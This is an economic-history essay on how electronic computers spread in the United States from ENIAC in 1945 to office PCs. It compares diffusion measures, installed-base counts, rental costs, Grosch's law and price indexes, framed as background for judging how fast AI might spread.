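# How quickly computers spread from ENIAC to the office desk, and what that implies for AI

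## The machines, and what it means for them to have spread

The electronic digital computer came into use in the 1940s as a room-sized machine for military and scientific calculation. By the end of the 1980s more than a third of American workers used a computer on the job. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology among its possible users after its first use.

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change work slowly often point to the history of computers. They argue that computers took about forty years to get from the laboratory to the office desk, so AI may need decades too. This comparison relies on the forty-year figure, which depends on which machine we count from and what we count as arrival. The best statistical series are American, so any numerical account mainly describes the United States.

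### From ENIAC to the personal computer

The usual starting point is ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, which the University of Pennsylvania built for the U.S. Army between 1943 and 1945. The Army wanted it to compute firing tables, which gunners used to aim. Each pairing of a weapon with a type of ammunition needed its own table, and each table required computing many trajectories. Weik (1961), in *The ENIAC Story*, reports that a skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to compute a single 60-second trajectory, while a differential analyser (a mechanical device for solving equations of motion) took 15 minutes and ENIAC took 30 seconds. ENIAC was therefore about 2,400 times as fast as the person.

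The first ENIAC contract, signed in June 1943, committed $61,700, and nine supplements raised the total to $486,804.22. The machine weighed over thirty tons and occupied 1,800 square feet, with most of the equipment in 42 panels around three sides of a room, according to the U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961). Sources differ slightly on the number of vacuum tubes (the glass valves that served as electronic switches before the transistor) and the power they used. The Ordnance Corps gives 19,000 tubes and about 174 kilowatts. The Office of Naval Research's *A Survey of Automatic Digital Computers* (1953), a catalogue of nearly one hundred machines, lists about 18,000 tubes and 200 kilowatts.

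ENIAC at first had no stored list of instructions. To give it a new problem, the staff broke the calculation into short sequences of single operations, such as one addition or one multiplication. They set switches on the unit that would carry out each operation, and ran cables between units so that each one, on finishing, would send a pulse to start the next. A separate unit, the master programmer, counted repetitions and moved the machine from one sequence to another. Haigh, Priestley and Rope's *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* (2014) cites a member of the Army's team who likened the job to designing a special-purpose computer out of ENIAC's parts for every new application. The hardware also limited how complicated a program could be. A program could contain at most 24 multiplication instructions, because the multiplier had 24 sets of controls and each instruction needed its own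 set.

Franz Alt, who worked with ENIAC, recalled in 1972 that a new problem required thousands of wires, which took several days to plug in and many more to check. He said the machine typically switched problems only once every few weeks. *Programming the ENIAC* (da Cruz, 2011) reproduces the passage. The 2,400-fold gain was therefore useful only for calculations that somebody wanted to repeat many times.

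In April 1948 a group working from ideas of the mathematician John von Neumann finished permanently rewiring ENIAC to obey a fixed set of numbered instructions. From then on, programmers entered those numbers on banks of switches. Haigh and colleagues count the converted ENIAC as the first computer to run a program in the modern form. The Army shut it down on October 2, 1955, because two newer machines at the same laboratory cost far less to operate.

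Nobody could buy an ENIAC, and the naval survey lists no copies as available. Ideas and people spread from it instead, and the ideas had advanced beyond the machine before it even reached the Army's laboratory. In 1946 computing pioneers from across the United States, and a few from England, gathered at the university to learn how to build their own computers. The organisers, who included ENIAC's designers, had not originally planned to let the students near it because they considered its approach already out of date.

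UNIVAC I, the Universal Automatic Computer, was a product. ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, planned it with the U.S. Census Bureau in mind, and the Bureau used it for part of the 1950 population census and all of the 1954 economic census, according to the Census Bureau's *UNIVAC I*. Reference works, including the Bureau's *1960 UNIVAC*, usually date its delivery to March 31, 1951. But the Bureau's longer history says the contract was signed that day, and the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 30th* says the Bureau began using the machine at the end of March but moved it to its own premises only some months later. The dedication ceremony in June took place at the makers' laboratory in Philadelphia, which fits the museum's version. A few months hardly matter over four decades, but the disagreement shows that even a "first delivery" can be hard to date.

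UNIVAC I was smaller than ENIAC but still large. TIME gives its dimensions as 14 by 7.5 by 8 feet, presumably for the central cabinet alone, while an Office of Naval Research survey gives about 25 by 50 feet for the installation, with 5,600 tubes. The survey also lists six sites, none of them a private business: the Census Bureau, the Air Force, the Army Map Service, a Navy research establishment, and two universities, at least one of them working for the Atomic Energy Commission. This agrees with Flamm's *Military Roots*, a chapter of his history *Creating the Computer*, which describes the first commercial computers as copies or adaptations of military designs. The survey's index gives IBM's 701, one of the earliest large computers that customers could rent, a second name, "Defense Calculator".

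From UNIVAC onward, the dominant type was the mainframe, a large central computer, usually rented, that specialist staff ran for a whole organisation. IBM's 650, due in July 1954, put mainframes within reach of many more customers. It still used vacuum tubes and stored its data on a spinning magnetic drum, but it came as three cabinets, the longest under seven feet, and IBM maintained it. The IBM 1401, announced in 1959, used transistors and suited firms that already kept their accounts on punched cards. System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of compatible machines, so customers could move up to a larger model and keep their programs.

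Two later types of machine changed who could have a computer. Minicomputers, such as the PDP-8 that Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1965, were small and cheap enough for a single department or laboratory to own. The microprocessor, which put a computer's central processor on one chip, then made the personal computer (PC) possible. The Altair 8800 of 1975 was a kit for hobbyists, while the Apple II and its rivals of 1977 came ready to use. The IBM PC of August 1981 made PCs respectable in offices, where they became common over the following years.

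Mainframes stood in rooms of their own and never entered most offices. Most office workers knew them by the forms that went in and the printouts that came back. Later, some workers had a terminal, a keyboard and screen connected to the central machine. The PC finally became common on desks, and it used the stored-program principle from the 1940s but almost none of the hardware. ENIAC itself never reached the office, so the question of how long it took to get there has no literal answer.

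### Six things "ubiquity" can mean

A claim that computers had become ubiquitous by some date may rest on any of several measures, and they can be decades apart.

*First use* is the date when somebody first does real work of the relevant kind with the technology. For electronic calculation, that is usually taken to be 1945, with ENIAC. For office work it is later, since Weik recalls no commercial application of electronic computers before about 1951. One of the earliest was at J. Lyons & Co., a London catering firm that built a computer called LEO (Lyons Electronic Office). According to the naval survey, LEO dates from 1951 and was best suited to routine clerical work.

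The *installed base* is the number of machines in place at a given date, as opposed to the number sold that year. It depends on what counts as a computer. Besides the six UNIVAC sites, the Office of Naval Research records more than 150 IBM Card-Programmed Electronic Calculators in use, machines that took their instructions from punched cards and a plugboard. Including them multiplies the total for 1953. A count of machines also gives a desktop PC the same weight as a mainframe serving a whole company, so the number of machines and the amount of computing power can change at quite different rates.

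The *share of organisations* is the fraction of firms or agencies that have, or can use, at least one computer. This share can rise early, because a company with ten thousand employees counts as an adopter once it has one mainframe, even if nearly all of those employees never touch it. A firm could also use a computer without housing one, since IBM already sold time on its card-programmed calculators through service bureaus.

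The *share of workers* is the fraction of employed people who use a computer in their job. It comes closest to what most people mean by computers reaching the office, and it lags the share of organisations for the reason just given.

*Intensity of use* is how much of their work adopters do with the technology. In a survey that records only whether people use a computer, a clerk who looks up one account balance a day counts the same as an analyst who spends eight hours in a spreadsheet.

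*Measurable benefit* is an improvement that shows up in time, cost or output. ENIAC's benefit was immediately measurable because it cut the time to calculate a trajectory from 20 hours to 30 seconds. A company has to compare the clerical hours saved with the cost of rent, programmers and reorganisation. For a whole economy, measuring the benefit means finding it in productivity statistics, where it may appear years after the machines do or be hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

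How long computers took to spread depends as much on the start date as on the measure. The table gives the years from four plausible starting points to three endpoints. The first two endpoints are when the share of American workers using a computer on the job reached given levels. The third is the mid-1990s pickup in American productivity growth, which many economists credit largely to computers.

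| Clock starts with | More than a third of workers (1989) | About half of workers (1997) | Faster productivity growth (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC (1945) | 44 years | 52 years | 50 years |
| UNIVAC I (1951) | 38 years | 46 years | 44 years |
| First popular PC kit (1975) | 14 years | 22 years | 20 years |
| IBM PC (1981) | 8 years | 16 years | 14 years |

The same history yields anything from 8 to 52 years, depending on where the count starts and stops. None of these figures is wrong, but they measure different things. Counting from 1945 includes several years when no customer could order an electronic computer, so it measures development as well as diffusion. Counting from 1981 makes the spread look too fast, because some of the people at keyboards in 1989 were using terminals on mainframes or minicomputers, and the PC arrived in a country that already had thirty years' worth of programmers,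 software firms and managers used to computer printouts. A fair comparison with a later technology has to measure both from the same stage to the same kind of endpoint.

### The logistic curve

When the measure is a share, a common way to describe its rise is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which climbs slowly, then fast, then levels off:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - m)))

Here t is the date in years. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off, and it need not be 100%, since some jobs never involve a computer. The midpoint m is the year when the share reaches half of K and is rising fastest. The rate r sets how steep the curve is. While the share is tiny, it grows at a nearly constant proportional rate, about 22% a year if r = 0.2. At any moment the proportional growth rate is r(1 - share/K), which falls as fewer people are left to adopt and reaches zero at the ceiling.

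A convenient summary of speed is the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Write p for share/K. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 - p)) = r(t - m)

The left side is ln(1/9), about -2.2, at p = 0.1 and ln 9, about 2.2, at p = 0.9, so the two dates are 2 ln 9 / r, or about 4.4/r, years apart. The rise from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9 takes 22 years if r = 0.2 and 11 years if r = 0.4. The result doesn't depend on K or m, so two technologies can spread equally fast in this sense even if nearly everybody ends up using one and only a small minority ends up using the other.

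In an invented example, the curve has a ceiling of 60% of workers, a rate of 0.2 and a midpoint in year 20. The share of workers using the technology is about 6% in year 9, 30% in year 20 and 54% in year 31. Someone who calls the technology ubiquitous at 30% and someone who waits for 54% will disagree by eleven years over the same data. The share will never reach 70%, because that is above the ceiling.

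The formula is much better at describing a finished diffusion than at forecasting one under way. Far below the midpoint the curve is almost a pure exponential, so early data can be used to estimate r but provide almost no information about K. With r = 0.2, a technology that will eventually reach 30% of workers and one that will reach 90% look the same in their first years if the second has its midpoint about five and a half years later. The formula also assumes a fixed ceiling, but in computing the ceiling rose. Mainframes could not plausibly have put a computer in front of half the workforce; minicomputers raised the limit somewhat and PCs raised it a great deal. A single S-curve from 1945 to the 1990s would combine several technologies, each with its own K, r and m, and its early slope would be gentle partly because the early machines could only ever have served a few people.

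## How many computers were installed, 1950 to 1975

Trade magazines, consultants and government offices began counting American computers in the early 1950s, so the record of installed computers is longer than the records for the other measures. But the counts are less reliable than they look. Two counts for 1955 differ by a factor of nearly twelve, mostly because the people counting defined "computer" differently.

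### What each count included

Secondary sources often repeat three figures: 240 mainframes in 1955, 21,600 in 1965, and 200,000 computers of all kinds in 1975. The first two appear in Wonder's *Installed Base of Computers from 1955 to 2015*, which a research service compiled largely from older books. Its attributions need care, since it credits a 1968 minicomputer figure to a census that the International Data Corporation, a market-research firm, took in 1963. The third comes from History of Information's *200,000 Computers are Operating in the U. S*, which calls it an estimate, says nearly all the machines were mainframes and minicomputers, and names no source. The original counts behind all three figures are therefore uncertain, so it makes sense to test the figures against others with known definitions.

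The only counts for the earliest years are lists of individual machines. *Chronological Installations* reproduces a table that the OECD published in 1968. Besides UNIVAC I, the table lists nine designs that first ran in the United States between 1950 and 1952. Those nine designs accounted for 14 machines in total, including later copies.

Computers and Automation's *Digital Computer Census* (1962), compiled by the consulting firm Diebold Group, has the clearest definitions. It counted 14,453 machines at the end of 1961: 3,570 general-purpose computers with vacuum tubes, 3,742 with transistors, and 7,141 "miscellaneous" devices. Of the miscellaneous devices, 4,800 were IBM 604s. A 604 read numbers from a punched card, put them through a short series of operations wired on a plugboard, and punched the result. It was electronic and digital but had no stored program, whereas even the smallest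 machines in the vacuum-tube class were internally programmed. Without the miscellaneous devices, the total is 7,312, about half as many.

The same problem is worse for 1955. *1955 computer survey in US* (Ciardiello, 2009) recounts that the magazine *Electronics* reported in June that nearly 2,800 digital computers were installed, with about 1,700 more on order for business. IBM counted 31 of its large 700-series computers and 80 of the smaller 650 that year, leaving out simple electronic calculators and desk machines. Remington Rand had installed 23 UNIVACs of two types. If these two makers had only 134 such machines between them, most of the 2,800 must have been card calculators or something similar, and a figure of 240 mainframes by the end of the year is believable.

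Counts may also differ because some include computers abroad. Diebold's count appears to cover computers "made by United States manufacturers" wherever they were installed. Its figure for 1961 is 7,312, while the annual series that contains the 240 and the 21,600 has 6,150, which is 16% lower. Exports could explain the gap. Time reported that in the mid-1960s IBM had 13,000 computers in the United States and 3,000 in Western Europe, so nearly a fifth of those machines were abroad.

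Two more sources cover the years between. *1961, Number of Computers Per Million Persons*, a digest of magazine articles from 1963, gives Diebold's totals as 4,718 for the end of 1960 and 7,445 for the end of 1961. The 1961 total is slightly higher than the sum of the published classes. History of Information's *35,000 Computers Are Operational in the United States* takes its 1967 figure from a book on computers in the humanities published that year.

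| Date | Count | What was counted | Machines abroad | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–52 | 14 | Nine designs first run in these years, with later copies; UNIVAC I left out | No | *Chronological Installations* |
| June 1955 | Nearly 2,800 | "Digital computers", evidently including card calculators | Not stated | Ciardiello |
| 1955 | 240 | Mainframes | No | Wonder |
| End of 1960 | 4,718 | General-purpose computers | Possibly | *1961, Number of Computers Per Million Persons* |
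| End of 1961 | 7,312 | General-purpose computers of American make | Probably | Computers and Automation |
| End of 1961 | 14,453 | The same, plus card calculators and similar devices | Probably | Computers and Automation |
| December 1962 | 12,882 | General-purpose computers of American make, with some small card machines | Probably | Computers and Automation |
| 1965 | 21,600 | Mainframes | Probably not | Wonder |
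| 1967 | 35,000 | Computers in operation | No | History of Information |
| 1975 | 200,000 | Nearly all mainframes and minicomputers | No | History of Information |

The rows do not form a single series, so the fall in the number of computers that the table shows during 1962 is not real. The December 1962 figure comes from the magazine's own monthly census, which included 912 UNIVAC 60 and 120 machines. A year earlier, Diebold had put machines of that type among the miscellaneous devices.

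Other estimates roughly support the figure of 21,600 for 1965. Time put IBM's share of the American market at 74%. If that was a share of machines, IBM's 13,000 imply about 17,600 nationwide around 1965. A British minister's written answer to Parliament, in Hansard (1967), put the United States at 104 computers per million people in 1965, or about 20,000 in total.

Two other estimates are also consistent with the figure of 200,000 for 1975. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put the number at more than 100,000 in a study that seems to date from the early 1970s. The Government of Canada (1979), in a review of computing in six countries, reported one computer for every 940 Americans, or about 229,000 in a population of 215 million. The Canadian reviewers counted digital machines with a stored program that the user could change, but left out microcomputers, terminals and special-purpose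 business machines. They also suspected that the American estimates missed some small computers, so 200,000 may be too low.

### How fast the number grew

The number of installed computers rose 90-fold from 1955 to 1965, from 240 to 21,600, doubling about every 1.5 years. From 1965 to 1975 it rose a little more than ninefold, to 200,000, doubling about every 3.1 years. These doubling times assume steady growth within each decade and are calculated as T × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁), where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers at the start and end of a period of T years.

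The slowdown began before 1965. The annual series gives 4,400 computers for 1960, so the number doubled every 1.2 years in the late 1950s and every 2.2 years in the early 1960s. The slowdown was also sharper for mainframes than the doubling time of 3.1 years suggests, because the 1975 count includes minicomputers and the 1965 count does not. The Government of Canada found that the number of the smallest computers grew fastest in all six countries, by a substantial margin. GAO, the auditor of the American federal government, found that agencies were acquiring minicomputers faster than any other type.

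Spending grew about as fast as the number of computers in the early counts. According to *Analysis and Trends* (1961), part of a survey by BRL, the Army laboratory that had used ENIAC, annual American investment in computing equipment was $10 million in 1953, $100 million in 1956 and more than $1 billion by about 1961. That is a hundredfold rise in eight years, or a doubling about every 1.2 years.

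Counting card calculators as computers changes the growth rate as well as the total. With card calculators included, the number went from about 2,800 in mid-1955 to 14,453 at the end of 1961, doubling every 2.7 years. Without them, it went from 240 to 7,312, doubling every 1.2 years. Some of the new computers presumably replaced card calculators in firms that already processed their accounts electronically. The narrower count therefore shows how fast stored-program computers spread, but exaggerates how fast electronic data processing of any kind was reaching new users.

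The reason growth slowed so early is less clear. Demand for mainframes may already have been nearing a low limit, since few organisations had enough work to justify one. The late 1950s may also be a misleading baseline, because factories were only just starting to produce computers in quantity and almost any volume of sales would have multiplied a stock of 240. Both probably contributed, but a count of machines can't separate their effects.

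### How rare a computer on the premises remained

Dutch researchers divided Diebold's computer counts by the American workforce outside farming and fishing, about 63.2 million people in 1959. *1961, Number of Computers Per Million Persons* gives their results as 75 computers per million workers at the end of 1960 and 118 at the end of 1961, or about one for every 8,500 workers. If a sixth of Diebold's machines were abroad, the 1961 figure would be closer to one for every 10,000.

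Dividing the number of computers by the number of firms gives a rough upper limit on the share of firms that had one. The United States had roughly 1.4 million corporations in 1965 and 2 million in 1975, according to federal tax returns. If every computer had belonged to a different corporation, about 1.5% of corporations would have had one in 1965 and about 10% in 1975. The true shares were lower, because large companies had several machines each and many computers belonged to governments and universities. Including partnerships and sole traders, which far outnumbered corporations, would lower the shares further.

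These percentages understate the share of people who worked for an organisation with a computer, because most owners were large organisations. They also leave out the customers of service bureaus, which Time reported were selling computer time for as little as $10 an hour by the mid-1960s. Even so, a computer in the building was unusual in 1965, twenty years after ENIAC, and most American firms still did not have one in 1975.

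### Who had them first

Demand for computers came first from defence, as the list of UNIVAC sites suggests. According to the Army survey published by BRL, the Department of Defense paid for the development of computers because national defence could not wait for commercial demand to produce them. Flamm adds in *Creating the Computer* that the military indirectly financed even the projects of Eckert and Mauchly, who were betting on a commercial market that did not yet exist. The OECD's table includes 50 of IBM's AN/FSQ-7 and AN/FSQ-8 machines, built for the Air Force's air-defence network from 1957. They were a small part of the national count but were among the largest computers of their day.

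Aircraft and missile makers had similar calculations to do. In 1955 National Cash Register was delivering two special-purpose computers to Convair in San Diego to solve differential equations. Banks, by contrast, had large volumes of paper to process. Ciardiello describes a machine that Burroughs installed at the First National City Bank of New York, which handled up to 130,000 travellers' cheques on a busy day. Its optical reader read the serial numbers on 7,200 cheques an hour and did the work of 50 clerks.

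By 1961 the list was much longer. BRL found computers in almost every commodity industry, including oil, steel and rubber, for scientific and commercial work. Insurance companies, banks and transport firms used large systems for accounting, bookkeeping and reservations. Government remained the largest single customer. According to Time, it had 1,767 machines in the mid-1960s, not counting most of the Pentagon's secret ones. That is about a tenth of the national total implied by IBM's market share.

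Universities were early users of computers but never a large part of the market in these years. The Government of Canada concluded that in virtually all cases computing began in universities, passed to government and the military, and grew quickly only when it reached business, where payroll and accounting came first. Universities were early because they built their own machines and trained the people who later ran everyone else's. But History of Information's *There are Forty Computers on American University Campuses* gives only 40 campus computers for 1957, about 3% of the mainframes then installed.

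### What the IBM 1401 changed

The IBM 1401 did more than any other model to turn computers into ordinary business equipment. The first was installed in September 1960, and by the end of 1961 IBM had delivered 1,750 and held orders for 5,200 more, according to Diebold's count. By then the 1401 made up nearly half of all transistorised computers and almost a quarter of all general-purpose ones. IBM's earlier success, the 650, reached about 1,500 American installations in total, according to the OECD's table.

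The monthly censuses in Computers and Automation show that the pace continued, with the number of installed IBM 1401s rising from 3,850 in December 1962 to 4,850 in February 1963. By then the 1401 made up about a third of all the computers listed. The increase over those two months was about four times the number of mainframes of every make in the United States in 1955, and another 3,900 were still on order. A 1401 rented for about $2,500 a month, compared with $4,000 for a basic 650, but the lower rent was only part of its appeal to firms that already kept their accounts on punched cards.

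*Chronological Installations* also includes a December 1962 list of Australian installations. Of its 38 commercial entries, 11 are for machines still on order, and 13 involve a 1401. The customers include the airline Qantas, the steelmaker BHP, Ford's factory at Geelong, an oil company and a drug company, all large firms whose business was not computing or defence.

### How far other countries trailed

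In *The State of Digital Computer Technology in Europe*, Blachman (1961) judged Britain to be the leading computing country after the United States, followed by West Germany, the Soviet Union, France and Japan. This ranking covered the whole field, including design and manufacture. Britain ranked lower in computers in use per person.

The cover of the September issue of Computers and Automation (1963) was a map of the number of computers per million working people at the start of 1962. The figures ran from about 18 in Austria to about 36 in West Germany, Belgium and France and 68 in Switzerland, against 118 in the United States. The estimates in Hansard, which are per million of the whole population, show the next few years:

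| Computers per million people | 1962 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | – | 104 | 144 |
| Switzerland | 23 | 43 | 50 | 63 |
| West Germany | 12 | 26 | 32 | 48 |
| Britain | 10 | 20 | 26 | 37 |
| France | 11 | 22 | 26 | 31 |

The minister who supplied these figures warned that comparisons between countries were unreliable, because each country might define "computer" differently. But in 1965 the United States had four times as many computers per person as Britain, a gap that is probably too large for definitions to explain.

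Britain was about five years behind the United States. The United States had about 26 computers per million people at the end of 1960 on Diebold's count, and passed 37 during 1961. Britain reached those levels in 1965 and 1966. The number of computers doubled every two years or so in both countries during this period, so a fourfold difference amounted to only four or five years of growth.

Hungary was much further behind. It installed its first computer in 1959 and in the late 1970s had one for every 12,500 people, compared with one for every 940 in the United States. Hungary's own contribution to the Government of Canada review put its lag at eight to ten years. The Canadian reviewers thought the gap was narrowing, and noted that Hungary's ratio of people to computers was close to Canada's about ten years earlier.

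## Why computing stayed in central rooms: price, size and economies of scale

In the early 1960s even a cheap general-purpose computer cost about as much per month as two clerks, so giving one to every office worker was far too expensive. Large computers also did more work per dollar than small ones. An organisation that needed computing therefore had good reason to rent one machine, put it in a room with its own staff and send the work there.

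### What a computer cost an office around 1960

Most customers rented their computers by the month, with maintenance included. The Diebold count that Computers and Automation published in 1962 sorted transistorised computers into five classes, partly by rent. The table gives an example from each class and compares its rent with a clerk's pay, using $350 a month as a rough figure for the early 1960s, though pay varied with seniority.

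| Class | Monthly rent | Example | Rent of the example | Equivalent in clerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | Under $2,000 | Monrobot XI | $700 | 2 |
| Small | Under $12,000 | IBM 1401 | $2,500 | 7 |
| Medium | $12,000–25,000 | IBM 7070 | $24,000 | 69 |
| Large | $25,000–75,000 | IBM 7090 | $64,000 | 183 |
| Extra large | Over $75,000 | IBM 7030 ("Stretch") | $300,000 | 857 |

The "desk" class meant machines with about 20,000 bits of storage, enough for a page or so of text, and no magnetic tape or fast printer. It did not refer to physical size.

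The 1401's $2,500 monthly rent covered only a basic system. BRL's *IBM 1401* (1961) breaks down a rent of $2,475 into $1,200 for the processing unit, $550 for a machine that read and punched cards, and $725 for a printer. One user paid about $8,300 for a system with magnetic tape. The Computer History Museum puts the rent for a typical 1401 at $6,500 a month, about the pay of 19 clerks. Rent covered only one shift, or 176 hours a month, according to the museum's *IBM Rental Practice*. IBM metered the machines and charged extra for longer use.

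But many customers were already renting other equipment. The museum compares the rent of an entry-level 1401 with that of three accounting machines and a calculator, so a firm with a punched-card department could pay for much of the computer by returning its old machines. Firms that kept their books by hand did not have this option. Western Electric's plant at Laureldale, Pennsylvania, was considering a 1401 at $4,610 a month. Its planners expected to move payrolls and order accounting onto it and save on card equipment and staff, while using only a quarter of the computer's capacity.

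The 1401 needed a room of 239 to 463 square feet and weighed 1.5 to 6 tons, depending on the configuration. The largest version drew about 12 kilowatts. Nearly all the electricity a computer used turned into heat, which the building had to remove. Ordinary air conditioning with spare capacity could usually cool a 1401, but BRL found that large systems usually needed separate cooling and that many might need reinforced floors or specially constructed buildings.

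Transistors greatly reduced the power and cooling that computers needed. BRL's survey found about 710 vacuum tubes per kilowatt in the older machines and about 6,000 transistors per kilowatt in the newer ones. IBM (1959) claimed that its transistorised 7090 cut power and cooling needs by up to 70% compared with the 709, its vacuum-tube predecessor.

Staff were a further cost. One or two people could run a very small computer, but a large one had a crew of engineers and technicians to maintain it, and a group of mathematicians and operators to prepare and run the work. Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, estimated how total costs rose with rent, using records from 1,039 computer installations in the federal government. Total costs included card punching, programming support, management, the site and supplies. His equation was

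ln X = 1.9016 + 0.7657 ln R

where R is the rent and X the total operating cost, both apparently in thousands of dollars a month. For a computer renting at $2,500, the equation gives a total of about $13,500 a month. For one renting at $64,000, it gives about $162,000. Rent was therefore less than a fifth of the cost of running the small computer and about two-fifths of the cost of running the large one.

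These totals are only rough guides for a particular office. Selwyn fitted the equation to averages for eight groups of installations, so it does not reflect the differences within each group. Among the installations with the lowest rents, the standard deviation of total costs was larger than their average. Federal accounting also differed from commercial accounting, although he thought the general pattern would hold in business.

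### Grosch's law

In the late 1940s Herbert Grosch proposed a rule relating a computer's power to its price:

computing power = C × (system cost)²

C depends on the technology of the time. Suppose a computer rents for $5,000 a month and does a million calculations a month, at half a cent each. Under Grosch's law, a computer of the same generation that rents for $10,000 a month does four million, at a quarter of a cent each. The cost per calculation is the system cost divided by computing power, which equals 1/(C × system cost), so doubling the system cost halves the cost of each calculation.

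This gave organisations a strong reason to share. If ten departments each rented a computer for $2,500 a month, they would pay $25,000 a month in total. A single computer with the same combined power would cost about $7,900 a month, or √10 (about 3.2) times as much as one small computer. If the departments spent the full $25,000 on one computer, they would get ten times as much computing power as from their separate machines.

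Staff and other running costs strengthened the case for sharing. In Selwyn's equation, doubling the rent multiplies total operating cost by 2^0.7657, or about 1.7. If the computer then does four times as much work, the full cost of each calculation falls to about 43% of what it was, compared with 50% if only rent is counted.

A larger computer saved money only if there was enough work to fill it. A firm that needed only a million calculations a month gained nothing from the extra capacity of a computer that could do four million. Grosch's law therefore favoured centralisation most in large organisations, where many departments could keep one machine busy.

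A test of Grosch's law has to compare computers from the same period, because technology also improves over time. IBM described the 7090 as at least five times as fast as the 709, and it rented for 1.6 times as much. Grosch's law would predict a gain of about 2.6 times, so most of the rest presumably came from better technology, which raised C. Kenneth Knight, whose results Selwyn reports, separated the effect of price from that of technology by comparing only models introduced in the same year. He found that performance rose with price to the power of 2.5 for scientific work and 3.1 for commercial work. Doubling the price therefore bought 5.7 times the performance for scientific work and 8.6 times for commercial work, compared with the four times that Grosch's law predicts.

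These figures may describe how manufacturers set prices rather than what computers cost to make. Selwyn thought there were enough competing suppliers to make this unlikely, although he accepted that a single manufacturer priced its own range partly by performance. Competition was probably a weaker check than he supposed, since IBM had about three-quarters of the American market. Either way, customers got more for their money from a large machine. But an advantage that came from pricing could disappear as soon as a competitor sold small computers cheaply.

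Selwyn also looked at whether customers behaved as if large computers were more economical. He compared the sizes of nearly 10,000 computers in 119 manufacturing industries with the sizes of the establishments that used them. His test relied on economist George Stigler's survivor principle, which holds that in a competitive market the plant sizes that last are the efficient ones. He concluded that firms behaved as if there were substantial economies of scale, and he found no sign that even the largest computers on sale had reached the most efficient size.

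Yet most installed computers were fairly small, even though economies of scale should have led neighbouring firms to share large ones. Selwyn thought firms had several reasons not to share. Managers wanted to control the computer and be able to put urgent work first. They worried about data security, and some enjoyed the prestige of having their own computer. Moving to another model could also mean paying again for programs written for the old one. Grosch's law therefore better explains why a company centralised its own computing than why it didn't share a computer with other companies.

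### Ways round the cost

Service bureaus let customers pay for the work they needed without renting a whole computer, finding space for it or hiring operators. This suited firms with too little work to keep a machine busy. But customers had to send out their cards or papers, wait for the results and accept that other customers' jobs might come first.

Time-sharing spared users the trip to the computer and most of the wait. A program often leaves part of the computer idle, for instance while it reads a tape or waits for someone to type. A time-sharing system uses those gaps to run other people's programs, switching between them quickly enough that many users can work at once. Each user had a terminal connected by telephone line and could pay according to use. Selwyn ran his own statistical analysis on a time-sharing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It used an IBM 7094,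 a model that rented for about $70,000 a month.

To share a computer, customers had to lease terminals and pay for telephone lines, and the computer needed additional hardware and complicated software. Selwyn reported that the software for one large system might cost as much as $6 million. Time-sharing saved money only if these costs were smaller than the savings from using a large machine.

In the 1960s, economies of scale seemed important enough that people began to debate whether computing should become a public utility, like electricity. If one very large supplier could always undercut several smaller ones, competition would end in a monopoly that the government might have to regulate. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulated the telephone companies, opened an inquiry into the links between computing and communications in November 1966. Selwyn thought utility status was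 justified only if sharing cost less than it saved, and he wanted policy to make sharing easier.

Terminals let an organisation's office staff use its central computer from their own desks. Greenstein (1996), in *From Superminis to Supercomputers*, describes improvements in hardware and operating systems that let many people make quick enquiries to one central database. Banks, insurers and other large organisations used these improvements in inventory and reservation systems. Clerks no longer had to wait for a printout, but they still depended on the central machine and the department that ran it.

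Minicomputers removed that dependence. The December 1962 census gives a purchase price of about $175,000 for Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-1, first installed in 1959, and about $75,000 for its PDP-4, first installed in 1962. BRL estimated that a computer's monthly rent was typically about 3% of its purchase price, which would put the PDP-4 at $2,250 a month, slightly less than the most basic 1401. A laboratory could buy a minicomputer from its own budget and decide what to run on it.

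General-purpose software for minicomputers improved during the 1970s, and users moved some of their smaller tasks off mainframes. According to industry figures in Greenstein (1994), *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?*, mainframe shipments rose from just over $5 billion in 1976 to $10.6 billion in 1982, while minicomputer shipments rose from $1.8 billion to $7.7 billion. Minicomputer shipments therefore grew from about a third of the value of mainframe shipments to nearly three-quarters.

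The microprocessor then made processors cheap enough for one person's computer. The Butler Cox Foundation's *The Trends in Data Processing Costs* (1980) reports that the cost of a flip-flop, a circuit that holds one binary digit, fell by 6% a year with vacuum tubes, 9% with transistors and 30% with integrated circuits. The price of Intel's 8080 microprocessor fell by 60% a year from 1974 to 1979, or almost a hundredfold overall. The foundation warned that the 8080 was an extreme case. A usable computer also needed memory, a keyboard, a screen and data storage, so its price could not fall as fast as the chip's.

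Microprocessors also undermined Grosch's law, which assumes that computers of every size use the same technology. Under the law, a computer with a thousandth of a mainframe's price would have a millionth of its power, but the personal computers of the early 1980s did far better. By then the law no longer held across the whole range from PCs to mainframes, though it may have lasted longer among machines of one type. Knight's and Selwyn's tests date from the 1960s, too early to show when the law began to fail.

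Personal computers did not immediately replace the central computer room. In 1981, according to Greenstein, businesses mostly used personal computers as sophisticated terminals and considered them a substitute for a mainframe only for very small problems.

### The fall in quality-adjusted price

Rents alone don't show how much cheaper computing became, because each generation of machines could do more. Economists usually correct for this with a hedonic price index. They collect the prices and features of many models over several years and estimate an equation such as

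ln(price) = a + b ln(speed) + c ln(memory) + d(year)

The coefficients b and c show how price varies with speed and memory among the models on sale. If b is 0.5, a computer twice as fast as another with the same memory costs about 41% more. The year term d measures the remaining change in price. If d falls by 0.22 from one year to the next, a computer with the same speed and memory has become about 20% cheaper. The index links these yearly changes.

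Greenstein tabulates a computer price index that Jack Triplett built from several earlier studies. The index, set at 100 in 1972, fell from 3,640.9 in 1957 to 16.3 in 1983, about a 223-fold drop. Prices fell by an average of 19% a year, halving about every 3.3 years. The decline was about 23% a year up to 1965 and about 15% a year after 1972.

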